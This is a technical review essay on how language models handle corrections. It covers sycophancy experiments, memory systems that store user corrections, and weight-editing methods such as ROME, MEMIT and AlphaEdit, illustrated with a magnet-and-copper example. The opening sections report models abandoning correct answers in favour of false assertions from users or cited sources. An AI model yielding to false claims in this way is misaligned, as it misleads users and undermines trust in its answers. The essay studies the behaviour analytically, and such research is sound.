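Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, added an assertion to multiple-choice questions and recorded how often a model adopted the asserted answer. The assertion was false for half the questions, which the model had previously answered correctly, and true for the other half, which it had answered incorrectly. Claude Opus 5 adopted the asserted answer 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% of the time when it came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%.

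Sonnet would therefore be easy to correct about copper and easy to mislead about pennies, while Opus would be stubborn about both. Neither is ideal. A model that judged assertions perfectly would adopt all the true ones and none of the false ones, and so score 50% from either kind of source. (A model that picked half of them at random would score 50% too, so the combined figure is only a rough guide.)

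Shapira and colleagues argue that sycophancy is mainly a mistake about evidence and not an attempt to please. They say models revise their answers in response to whatever appears in the prompt and give too much weight to a user's unsupported opinion. Several of their results fit this view. Models followed a false claim more often when the prompt gave its source a better record of accuracy. When the user and a trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. It also made little difference whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer, which should have mattered if the models were trying to please the user.

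Models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. Training on human approval could have created a habit of agreeing that persists even when the user isn't watching. The experiment with the private grader is good evidence against deliberate flattery during the conversation, but weaker evidence about where the habit came from.

Yielding to users and accepting answers from trustworthy sources seem to rely partly on the same weights. When Shapira and colleagues told models not to defer to users, the models also became less willing to accept answers from trustworthy sources. In two small open-weight models, the researchers then found 1,000 weights, out of billions, whose removal made the model yield less to users. Removing them also made it accept fewer correct answers from experts and reference works. A separate search for the weights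 behind accepting such sources found about a third of the same 1,000, compared with 70 to 85% when the original search was repeated with new examples.

Ma and colleagues reached a similar result through training. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to stick to its answers on fact-checking questions. The rate at which it gave up right answers fell by 32.9 percentage points, but the rate at which it corrected wrong answers after a reference note also fell, by 53.7 points. Training models both to keep right answers and to accept corrections worked better, but in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, the two abilities still did not improve together.

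The trade-off is probably avoidable, since joint training succeeded in the other nine combinations. But it means that a low sycophancy score is not enough to show that a model handles corrections well, because the same model might fail to learn that copper is not magnetic.

### Does it matter how the user objects?

A user can object without offering a better answer, as in "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) tested this objection on four open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. Its benefit depended on how much the model could write before giving its final answer. With a limit of 96 tokens, Qwen3 4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. With a limit of 1,024, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%.

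Lee gives a simple formula for the overall effect. Let *a* be the model's accuracy before the objection, *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* the share of right answers it abandons. The change in accuracy is

Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

The objection therefore helps only if *a* is below c/(c + k). Qwen3 4B was right 66% of the time, which is below its break-even point of about 76% with the longer replies, so its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. A model that was right 90% of the time, with the same *c* and *k*, would lose about 8 points. So routinely asking "are you sure?" is most useful with a model that is often wrong.

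*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) found that objecting or asking again repaired very few errors, while stating the correct answer was highly effective. The test used short factual questions and several older open-weight models. In one experiment, Qwen2.5 7B gave 81 wrong answers that it repeated when asked again. Asking more times repaired two, and starting a new conversation repaired none. Stating the correct answer repaired 75 to 95%, depending on the wording.

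The difference from Lee's results probably comes from the questions. A model can work out the answer to many multiple-choice questions if it has room to reason, but reasoning helps less with a name or date it never learned. Tran also requested brief answers when asking again.

Stating a plausible wrong answer also changed the models' answers, and turned many right ones into wrong ones. The models often copied the user's answer word for word, so a changed answer is poor evidence that they had classified it as true. "A penny is copper" and "a magnet cannot attract copper" could be about equally effective at changing these models' answers, although only the second is generally true.

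Mentioning a source makes a claim more persuasive, but doesn't guarantee it is true. Shapira and colleagues found that a user's report of a lookup result influenced most models nearly as much as the lookup tool itself. A model will probably believe a user who writes that the Royal Mint describes modern pennies as steel, but it might also believe one who misremembers and writes that the Mint describes them as copper. A model that can search the web could check the claim before accepting it.

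Evidence also has to address the question. When Tran gave the models retrieved sentences that contained the right answer, they corrected 67 to 76% of their persistent errors. With sentences that didn't contain it, they corrected at most 12%, or 16% under a different scoring method. This suggests that a user asking about a copper pan is more likely to get the right answer by mentioning copper than by objecting only that some metals aren't magnetic.

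## Can a user's corrections be stored and reused without retraining?

A user's corrections can be saved in a memory and reused in later conversations without changing the model, and the user can read, edit or delete them. But the program that manages the memory has to find the right correction for each new question, and saved corrections may go out of date or contradict each other.

### Two early kinds of memory

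*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) stored a model's own answers to yes-or-no questions about 85 animals and plants. A second program compared these answers with 2,612 rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". Every answer and rule had a weight, and the program flipped answers when this reduced the combined weight of flipped answers and broken rules. The system also added earlier answers to the model's prompt. For example, the model answered that a swallow has gills, but changed this answer when the prompt included its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish. Together, the two methods raised the model's F1 score from 69.3 to 86.6.

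The model's main fault was answering "yes" too often. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it accepted "a poodle is a bathroom". The rules removed many of these errors but sometimes overruled a right answer. The model correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the program changed this to "a rat is a cat" because rats have tails and catch mice. An exception such as "penguins cannot fly" could be overruled in the same way, because it violates any rule that birds fly and is kept only if its weight is high enough. In a brief test, a person corrected about six wrong answers early on, and the final F1 score rose by 2 points more than those corrections alone would have raised it.

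*MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) saved corrections from simulated users, but these corrections were about what a question meant, not about facts. Asked for a word similar to "good", GPT-3 answered "wood", which only sounds similar. The user explained that "similar to" refers to meaning, and MemPrompt saved this explanation with the question. When the user later asked for a word similar to "surprised", it found the earlier question and added the explanation to the prompt, and GPT-3 answered "amazed". Across five kinds of question about words, the share that GPT-3 understood correctly rose from 37% to 98%.

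### How TeachMe works

TeachMe stores statements about the world, as BeliefBank does, but they come from users. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues built it around a model with 11 billion parameters, and it answers a question in these steps:

1. It turns each possible answer into a statement, such as "a magnet can attract a penny" and "a magnet cannot attract a penny".
2. It searches the memory for up to five saved facts that share words with the question and its possible answers.
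3. For each statement, the model writes up to six explanations, each consisting of premises that are supposed to imply the statement. One explanation can start in any way, but each of the others must start with a different saved fact.
4. It asks the model whether each premise is true, and rejects the explanation if the model answers "no".
5. It scores the remaining explanations and gives the answer with the best one.
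6. If the answer is wrong, the user corrects a false premise or adds a missing one. The program saves the correction and tries the question again.

The penny dialogue shows how an exception enters the memory, which starts empty. The program saves the user's first reply, "a penny is made of copper", and makes the model start its next explanation with it. The model completes that explanation with "a magnet can attract copper". The user clicks a button to mark this premise as false, and the program saves the opposite, that a magnet can't attract copper. The user can therefore supply an exception just by recognising a false premise.

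The later question about a copper pan shares the words "magnet", "attract" and "copper" with the saved exception, so the search finds that exception. The model then only has to add that a copper pan is made of copper.

Step 3 makes the model more likely to use the user's facts, but the model can still reject them in step 4. In one test, the question was what a plant needs to benefit from rain. The program retrieved the saved fact that xylem carries water from a plant's roots to its leaves, and the model used it in a valid explanation. But the model then gave the fact a very low score for truth (0.045), and the system answered "dirt" instead of "xylem". An exception could be rejected in the same way if the model's over-general belief is strong enough.

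A user's correction can fix an answer without fixing the general belief behind it. In one conversation with a real user, TeachMe concluded that gills allow seagoing birds to breathe, because aquatic animals breathe with gills and a seagoing bird is an aquatic animal. The user replied that birds do not have gills, and the system changed its answer to flounder, which was correct. But its new explanation still included the premise that aquatic animals breathe with gills. The exception covered only birds, so a later question about whales could well have produced the same mistake.

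### Did teaching improve later answers?

Dalvi Mishra and colleagues taught the system on one set of questions and tested it on another, with no further corrections during the test.

| Test questions | Teacher | Right before teaching | Right after teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 from OBQA, a set of science questions | Simulated | 72.6% | 77.0% |
| 557 from QuaRTz, about how one quantity affects another | Simulated | 73.6% | 75.9% |
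| 26 selected from OBQA | Eight people | 38% | 55% |

The simulated user was a program that saved the most important fact from an explanation in the dataset whenever TeachMe got a training question wrong. This required feedback on only about 30% of the training questions, but the results were within about 1 percentage point of those with facts from all the training questions.

With the simulated user, the taught system scored only 1.8 points higher on each dataset than the same model did without writing explanations (75.2% on OBQA and 74.1% on QuaRTz). On OBQA, the memory turned 74 wrong answers into right ones, but the total number of right answers rose by only 22, so it must also have turned 52 right answers into wrong ones. In a sample of 50 of the improved answers, about a quarter were right only because an irrelevant fact happened to push the system towards the right answer.

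The eight real users worked for the same organisation as the researchers. Each taught the system with five questions, one for each of five science facts, in an average of 19 minutes. The 26 hidden test questions were about the same five facts. Out of 208 answers (26 questions for each of eight users), 41 changed from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong.

This is a much better ratio than in the simulation, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers had chosen facts that the system struggled with, and a memory filled from only five questions contains few irrelevant facts. Those irrelevant facts still did some damage. Before teaching, the system correctly chose salmon when asked what uses gills to breathe water, with penguins a close second. After teaching, it retrieved the fact that animals can use magnetic patterns to navigate, which made it choose penguins.

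None of these results measures the benefit of exceptions separately. The simulated user mostly supplied general science facts, such as "metals conduct electricity". Only 12% of the real users' corrections marked a premise as false, which is how the exception about copper arose. The tests are therefore evidence that stored facts in general can help with related questions, and the copper pan is only an illustration of an exception helping. To measure the effect of exceptions, a researcher would have to teach the system only exceptions, then ask about cases inside and outside their scope.

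### Finding the right correction

A saved correction helps only if the program can find it. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers that remained after the simulated teaching. In 54% of cases, the search missed the right fact even though it was in the memory. In another 24%, the memory did not contain the fact. The rest were due to bad explanations (12%) or bad scoring (10%). In a separate test on OBQA questions, the search returned the right fact among its top five results only 51% of the time.

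One of the missed facts was "a mammal is warm-blooded". The question asked which of four animals is warm-blooded, and the correct answer was the skunk. The question doesn't contain the word "mammal", so a search for shared words had little to match, and the system chose the toad. A search can miss exceptions for the same reason, because users often ask about an object without naming its category. For example, someone who asks whether a fridge magnet will stick to an old saucepan may not mention that the pan is copper.

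Searching stored corrections by meaning helps, but it can miss relevant ones when similar cases are described differently. Madaan and colleagues give the example of filling in a false time sheet at work and telling your parents you are studying when you are at a party. Both involve lying to someone in authority, but the descriptions have almost nothing else in common. On a set of such ethical questions, GPT-3 scored 34.4% without a memory, 38.5% with a standard search by meaning, and 45.2% when another model first predicted what kind of correction would be relevant and the program searched for that.

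The program could also skip the search and put every correction in the prompt. Madaan and colleagues tried this with as many recent corrections as would fit, but GPT-3's 2,048-token prompt limit left room for only a few. GPT-3 understood 80% of the questions about words correctly this way, compared with 98% when the program selected a relevant correction. The two methods did equally well on unscrambling words. Many current models accept prompts long enough for all of TeachMe's memory, which held at most about 2,000 short facts. Including them all would eliminate retrieval failures, but the model would have to pick out the relevant facts itself.

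### Deciding whether a correction applies

The most similar correction found by the search may still not apply to the question. "Can a magnet attract iron?" is worded almost like the exception about copper, but that exception doesn't apply to it. In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained a separate program, called a *scope classifier*, to judge whether a correction applies to a question. Their system, SERAC, also stores the corrections and uses a second, usually smaller language model to answer the questions they apply to.

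Let g(z, x) be the classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that correction z applies to question x. Let z* be the saved correction with the highest estimate, f the original model and h the second model. SERAC's answer is then

- h(z*, x) if g(z*, x) is at least 0.5
- f(x) otherwise

The original model never receives the correction, and it answers questions judged to be outside the correction's scope exactly as it would have before.

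The researchers tested SERAC on questions that followed from a correction and on others that only resembled it. For example, after a correction about which class of ship the USS *Lawrence* belonged to, the system should change its answer on whether the *Lawrence* belonged to a different class, but not its answer about the USS *Sumner*. With ten corrections in memory, SERAC correctly answered 91.3% of the questions that followed from a correction and changed only 2.8% of its answers to the others. The best rival method correctly answered 51.5% of the questions that followed from a correction.

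Most of SERAC's errors came from the classifier. It marked 85.5% of the harder in-scope questions as relevant, while the second model answered 98.7% of them correctly when given the correction. On a fact-checking task, the classifier correctly classified only 70.6% of the claims that resembled a correction but were outside its scope. The classifier learns what counts as within scope from labelled examples, so someone still has to decide whether a correction about copper should apply to aluminium foil.

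The second model was necessary because the original, with 770 million parameters, made poor use of text in its prompt. Given the retrieved correction directly, it answered only 27.8% of the harder in-scope questions correctly. Larger models use corrections in the prompt much better, and *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) dropped the second model and had the main one read the corrections. The paper also notes that SERAC uses only one correction at a time, which would be a serious limitation in the penny example, where the model needs to know both that the penny is copper and that magnets do not attract copper.

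#### Corrections with a stated condition

A user can also say when a correction should apply. In *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022) used corrections of the form "if *c*, then *q*", where *c* is a condition and *q* a consequence. The exception about copper would become "if an object is made of copper, then a magnet does not attract it".

For an input x, the system estimates the probability g(x, c) that the condition holds. It then mixes the model's original prediction f(x) with a prediction I(x, q) that takes the consequence into account:

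new prediction = g(x, c) · I(x, q) + [1 − g(x, c)] · f(x)

If the system assigns a 90% probability to the condition being true, the corrected prediction gets 90% of the weight. SERAC instead applies a correction either completely or not at all.

Murty and colleagues mostly tested this on restaurant reviews, which a model with about 770 million parameters had to classify as positive or negative. One correction stated that a review is negative if it describes food as weird. The system had to apply this to "the pizza at the restaurant was weird" but not to "the waiter was weird" or "the tacos were not weird". Applying a correction about food to pizza takes the same kind of inference as applying a fact about copper to a copper pan. The system got every case in this controlled test right. With the correction simply placed in the prompt, the model gave the right answer in 68.7% of the cases where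 the correction applied, and kept its original answer in only 63.8% of the cases where the correction did not apply.

Results on more varied text were mixed. The researchers wrote seven corrections for a system that identifies married couples in text, such as one stating that two people who have a son together count as a couple. Using all seven raised the F1 score from 65.5 to 72.9, but six of them lowered it when used alone. The system tended to apply a single correction too widely because it overestimated the probability that the correction's condition held. With all seven available, it usually ranked the most suitable one highest and used only that. By analogy, an exception about copper might work better if the memory also contained a fact about iron, so that a question about a nail could match that fact instead.

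Like SERAC, this system uses only one correction for each input, so it couldn't, for example, combine "caviar is a kind of food" with another correction about caviar.

#### Showing the model where a fact applies

*Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced in-context knowledge editing (IKE), which puts the new fact in the prompt along with worked examples of how a new fact should affect other answers. The model has to infer the scope from these examples, without a separate classifier. The program takes the examples from a collection of other facts, choosing those most similar to the new one. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the three kinds of example with Apple products. The last column gives equivalents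 for copper.

| Kind of example | Purpose | Apple example | Copper equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Repeat the new fact | The newest iPhone is the iPhone 17 | A magnet cannot attract copper |
| Update | Apply it to a reworded question | The latest iPhone is the iPhone 17 | Copper does not stick to magnets |
| Retain | Leave a neighbouring fact alone | The newest iPad is the iPad M5 Pro | A magnet can attract iron |

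None of the three kinds of example shows a consequence of a correction, such as the one about the copper pan. This may be one reason why IKE does better on rewordings than on consequences. In *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), IKE made Llama 2 7B answer over 99% of corrected questions and their rewordings correctly, but it scored only 71% on questions that require reasoning from the new fact and 64% on locality.

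Examples that protect neighbouring facts, called "retain" examples, can also weaken the correction. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier system that learned to choose examples for IKE. It was rewarded only when the model accepted the new fact, and it learned to leave out the "retain" examples. With Llama 3.2 3B, edit success was 87.1%, but the model kept only 41.0% of its answers about neighbouring facts. When Wang and colleagues also penalised damage to neighbouring facts and failures on rewordings, edit success rose to 91.1% and the model kept 63.4% of its neighbouring answers, while accuracy on rewordings fell slightly, from 79.1% to 77.7%. The two goals therefore conflict less than the earlier system's results suggested, although more than a third of the neighbouring answers still changed.

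The worked examples also take up space in the prompt and slow the model down, as *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) points out. This matters little for one correction about copper but would be a problem for a user with hundreds.

### Memories that have gone out of date

Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now have memory features that carry information about a user from one conversation to another. These memories can become false without anyone saying so. *STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who says they cycle to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant should no longer suggest cycling to work.

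STALE contains 400 such scenarios, hidden in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In half of them, the new message changes the earlier fact itself, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the other half, it changes another fact that affects the earlier one, like the broken leg. The researchers tested the models themselves and several memory programs, but not the memory features of the consumer assistants. The table gives the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the nine models they tested.

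| Type of question | Example | Same fact changed | Knock-on effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| Ordinary request | Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? | 71% | 55% |
| Request with an outdated premise | Can you plan bike maintenance, since the user rides every day? | 30% | 14% |

It scored 55.2% overall, compared with 15.7% for GPT-5.4. Both date from early 2026, and the strongest models at the end of the year may do much better.

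Some of the failures are also debatable. A request that begins "since the user rides every day" comes after the message about the broken leg, so a model could reasonably take it to mean that the leg has healed. In another scenario, a user who lived in Portland finds a bark scorpion in their boot during dry heat. The expected answer is that they no longer live in Portland, but they might just be on holiday.

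The drop in performance from direct questions to ordinary requests is more convincing. Models often correctly identified a memory as out of date when asked about it, but did not take this into account when making a plan. Similarly, a model might correctly answer that a magnet cannot attract copper, then suggest using one to pick up copper nails.

Chao and colleagues tested five existing memory programs with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and only LightMem improved its score, from 8.7% to 17.8%. For direct questions, LightMem retrieved the new information 77.5% of the time, but the answer was still wrong in 56.1% of those cases, so retrieval was not its main problem. It had usually kept the old memory as well. When new information arrived, LightMem found the related old memory 60.5% of the time, but classified only 3.3% of these memories as needing to change.

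Chao and colleagues therefore built a program, CUPMem, that resolves conflicts when it saves new information rather than when it answers a question. It looks for old memories that the new information might affect, even indirectly, and keeps each one, replaces it, marks it as outdated or marks the matter as unknown. Memories marked as outdated can no longer serve as current facts. CUPMem raised GPT-4o mini's score on their test from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from direct questions and prompts with outdated premises, while scores on ordinary requests were only 32% and 43%. Because the same researchers designed both the test and the program, a test by others would be more persuasive.

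STALE is about events in users' lives, where a new fact usually replaces an old one, but an exception often only narrows an old memory. Suppose an assistant has saved a note that the user sorts scrap metal with a magnet. When it learns that a magnet cannot attract copper, it should amend the note to say that the magnet won't pick up the copper. CUPMem could do this by replacing the note with a narrower one, but Chao and colleagues did not test such cases.

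A larger model won't necessarily handle outdated memories better. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) reports that the effect of outdated memories varies with model size and can change direction. It also cites earlier work in which larger models were sometimes more easily swayed by conflicting evidence.

### Corrections that contradict each other

Two saved corrections can conflict even when both users are right. An American user might save "a magnet cannot attract a penny", while a British user with a recent coin saves the opposite. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues expected such conflicts as a memory grows, but their system, TeachMe, could not detect or resolve them. Saving the coin's country and date with each correction would remove this conflict, though users would rarely think to mention them.

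If a user changes their mind, the newer correction should normally take precedence, but SERAC has no rule for this. It adds each correction to its memory, so the order in which it receives them makes no difference. Mitchell and colleagues present this as an advantage. But if a user first says that a magnet attracts nickel silver and later says that it doesn't, SERAC will use whichever sentence its classifier scores higher for the question.

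Deleting the old correction is safer, and TeachMe has a button for this. Deletion also avoids the difficulty that Park and colleagues found when a user withdraws a fact during a conversation, because a new conversation doesn't include the deleted fact. An unnoticed false correction is more harmful in a memory than in a single prompt, since the program can keep retrieving it. For example, TeachMe saved "A penny is made of copper" in the first dialogue, and this would keep causing wrong answers about modern British pennies until someone removed it.

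## How do editing methods write an exception into a model's weights?

A correction stored in the weights doesn't have to be looked up and takes up no space in the prompt. But users can't read or delete it as they can a saved sentence, and making one requires access to the weights, which only the developer has unless the model is open-weight. It is also hard to find which weights to change to correct a belief about copper, for example, because a model has millions or billions of weights and they aren't labelled by topic.

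### Fine-tuning on one sentence

The simplest method is *fine-tuning*, which continues the model's training on the correction. To make the model answer "no" to "Can a magnet attract copper?", a program calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the probability of "no". It moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises this probability, then repeats the process. Its goal is to minimise

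loss = −log p(y | x)

where x is the question, y is the answer the user wants, and p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to y. Nothing in this formula mentions iron. A model that learns to answer "no" about every metal scores as well as one that learns only about copper.

The arithmetic of a single layer shows why a correction spills over. The layer's weight matrix W (a table of numbers) turns an input vector u (a list of numbers) into an output Wu. In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) use the fact that the adjustment for one token is always a product of two vectors, δuᵀ, where δ measures how the loss depends on the layer's output and ᵀ turns a column into a row. With a step of size α, the new weights are W − αδuᵀ.

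If a question about iron gives the same layer the input u′, the layer's output changes by −αδ(uᵀu′). The dot product uᵀu′ is large when the two inputs point in similar directions and zero when they are at right angles. A correction about copper therefore affects the output for iron to the extent that the two produce similar inputs, which they probably do in a model that has learned that both are metals.

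In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) taught GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, the false claim that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. Ordinary fine-tuning also changed the model's output for the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan, to "the physical and biological aspects of the human mind".

Limiting how far each weight can move reduces the spillover but can make the correction too narrow. With such a limit, the model wrote in one context that Curie developed vaccines and in another that he discovered radium. Mitchell and colleagues found that mixing the correction with the model's original training data protects unrelated answers better, but the correction still fails to carry over to rewordings. This method also requires the original data, which few people have.

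### ROME: a layer as a store of keys and values

Meng and colleagues developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to make a more precise change. The method relies on a particular view of how transformers, the usual design for language models, recall facts.

A transformer represents each token as a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, a component called *attention* adds information from earlier tokens to the vector, and a small network called an *MLP* adds its own output. The MLP turns the vector into a longer one, k, then multiplies k by a matrix W. ROME treats this multiplication as a lookup. The *key* k represents a subject, such as the Space Needle, and the *value* Wk represents the model's information about it, such as its location in Seattle. One matrix can store many such pairs, at least approximately.

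To choose which layer to edit, the researchers used *causal tracing*. They ran the model three times on sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. normally, saving every internal vector
2. with random noise added to the subject's name, which usually makes the model get the answer wrong
3. with the same noise, but with one vector restored to its saved state

The *indirect effect* of a vector is the probability of the right answer in the third run minus its probability in the second. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At this token, the effect of the MLPs peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject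 when the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

Edits at these places worked well in their tests. But causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, as Cao, Wang and Schütze note in *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026), citing *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). Cao and colleagues compared two older models before and after successful edits and found that attention in the middle and later layers did most to promote the new answer. So ROME can change an answer without finding the one place where the model stores the fact.

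Once it has a layer, ROME makes an edit in three steps:

1. It finds the key for the subject, k\*, by averaging the keys that the model produces for 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name.
2. It searches for a new value, v\*, that would make the model give the new answer. The search also penalises changes to how the model completes a phrase such as "Copper is a", so that copper remains a metal.
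3. It changes W so that the key k\* retrieves the value v\*.

The formula for the last step is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| W, Ŵ | The layer's matrix before and after the edit |
| k\* | The key for the subject, here copper |
| v\* | The value that this key should retrieve after the edit |
| Wk\* | The value it retrieves now, so v\* − Wk\* is the change needed |
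| C | KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from a sample of Wikipedia text; it describes the directions in which ordinary keys point |
| C⁻¹ | The inverse of C |
| Λ | The change needed, divided by the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\* |

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*, because the two copies of (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\* cancel. Many other matrices also map k\* to v\*, but ROME's formula gives the one with the smallest total squared error for the sampled keys.

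### A worked example with three metals

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the formula; real keys have thousands of entries. The keys are copper (1, 0), bronze (0.8, 0.6) and iron (0.6, 0.8). The value is a single number, where positive means "a magnet attracts it" and negative means "a magnet does not". Before the edit, W is (1, 0.5), so the model has the over-general belief that a magnet attracts all three.

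To add the exception, we want copper's score to fall from 1 to −1, a change of −2. First let C be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. Then C⁻¹k\* is (1, 0), the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\* is 1, and Λ is −2. The new matrix is

Ŵ = (1, 0.5) − 2 × (1, 0) = (−1, 0.5)

Another key k receives a share (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\* of the change. Here that share equals the first entry of k, so bronze receives 80% of the change and iron 60%. Bronze falls from 1.1 to −0.5, which is right, since magnets don't attract ordinary bronze. But iron falls from 1 to −0.2, so the model now wrongly predicts that a magnet does not attract iron.

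The matrix C is supposed to limit this kind of damage. Suppose the sample of text mentions iron often, so C has the rows (4.24, 4.32) and (4.32, 6.76). The same formula then gives a Ŵ of about (−1, 1.78). Iron receives only 9% of the change, and bronze 42%.

| Metal | Does a magnet attract it? | Score before | Score after, C as the identity | Score after, C with much iron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | No | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
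| Bronze | No | 1.1 | −0.5 | 0.27 |
| Iron | Yes | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.82 |

The second version gets iron right but bronze wrong. In both cases, the edit spreads according to how similar the keys are, after adjusting for how common similar keys are in the sample. The formula doesn't account for what follows from the exception, so it would treat bronze the same way if "bronze" named a strongly magnetic alloy, as long as the key was the same.

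The copper pan has the opposite problem, because the first edit may not reach it. ROME takes the key for "copper pan" at the word "pan". If that key were (0, 1), the first edit would leave the pan's score at 0.5, and the model would still predict that a magnet picks it up. In a real model, attention carries information from "copper" to "pan", so the two keys probably overlap, but perhaps not enough for the edit to change the prediction.

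Meng and colleagues also note that ROME's edits work in only one direction. If "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" is edited, the reverse sentence, "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", needs its own edit. Similarly, an edit to what the model retrieves for "copper" may not affect how it continues "Metals that a magnet cannot attract include". Meng and colleagues intended ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical method for correcting models.

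### Writing many facts while protecting others

Correcting the belief that metals are magnetic would take exceptions for other metals as well as copper, but ROME writes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), by Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, introduced its successor, MEMIT, which can write thousands of facts at once. They tested it with up to 10,000 facts on GPT-J.

For a single layer, MEMIT adds this change to W:

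Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the keys for the new facts, and R contains the change needed for each. C₀ plays the same role as C in ROME, but is multiplied by a number that sets how much weight the old knowledge gets. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main difference between the two methods is that ROME makes the new key retrieve exactly the new value, while MEMIT balances fitting the new facts against preserving the old ones. In the example with three metals, if C₀ is the identity and copper is the only new fact, copper's score falls from 1 to 0 rather than −1.

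MEMIT compensates for this by spreading the edit over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). The edit to the first layer is meant to close a sixth of the gap between the old and new values, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on. The program recalculates the keys after each edit because changing one layer alters what later layers receive.

AlphaEdit gives more protection to old facts. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, start from the requirement that the change should have no effect on a chosen set of keys, K₀:

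ΔK₀ = 0, so (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀

Changes that satisfy this make up the *null space* of K₀. AlphaEdit calculates a matrix P that removes from any change the part that would affect the protected keys, and its update becomes

Δ = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and Kₚ holds the keys from earlier edits, so that a new correction disturbs them as little as possible. The protected keys come from 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia. Between them, so many keys point at least slightly in almost every direction, which would leave no room for an edit. AlphaEdit therefore ignores directions in which they are very weak, so in practice the protection is only approximate.

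In the example, protecting iron means that W can change only along (0.8, −0.6), the direction at right angles to iron's key. If we ignore AlphaEdit's penalty on large changes, W becomes (−1, 2). Copper's score is then −1 and iron's stays at 1, as intended, but bronze's is 0.4, which is wrong. If bronze were protected as well, W could not change in any direction, so copper could not be edited. Real layers have far more dimensions, which leaves more room for edits, but the same conflict can arise if the protected keys are too similar to the new one.

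AlphaEdit's larger problem with over-general beliefs is that it protects whatever the model currently recalls, true or false. If the sample includes a fact about aluminium, AlphaEdit is designed to preserve the layer's output for aluminium's key. That output may contribute to the false belief that a magnet picks up aluminium foil. To remove the general belief, a user would have to leave non-magnetic metals out of the sample and keep iron and nickel in.

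The choice of sample also affects other abilities. *Moir* (2026) reports that when AlphaEdit took its protected keys from Wikipedia text, Qwen3 lost nearly all its ability to solve maths and programming problems. With text chosen by the paper's own method, these abilities stayed close to their original level. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 were stable with either text.

### Training an editor to make better changes

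Another approach is to train a separate program to make edits. MEND, from Mitchell and colleagues, starts with the adjustment that fine-tuning would make, δuᵀ, and uses small networks to replace the vectors δ and u with better ones. Working with two vectors keeps these networks manageable, because for a 10,000-by-10,000 matrix they handle 20,000 numbers instead of 100 million.

The networks learn from practice edits. In each one, MEND edits the model with a correction, then tests it on a reworded version of the correction (x′, with the answer y′) and on an unrelated question. It minimises

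c × [−log p̃(y′ | x′)] + KL(p ‖ p̃)

where p gives the model's probabilities before the edit, p̃ gives them after it, and c sets the balance between the two goals. The first term rewards the right answer to the reworded question. The second, the KL divergence, measures how much the answer to the unrelated question has changed.

In the example, such an editor could learn to replace copper's key, (1, 0), with a vector at right angles to iron's. But its training does little to encourage this, because MEND picks the unrelated questions at random, so a practice edit about copper would seldom come with a question about iron. The training also doesn't include consequences, such as the one about the copper pan.

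*PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) changed the training so that the editor is trained on questions about the consequences of an edit. After an edit with "Keir Starmer was elected prime minister of the UK", for example, the model might have to answer what year the prime minister was born. The edit succeeds only if the model can combine the new fact with the information it already stores about Starmer. PropMEND also edits more layers than MEND, including lower ones, and accepts any sentence as the correction, while MEND needs a question and an answer.

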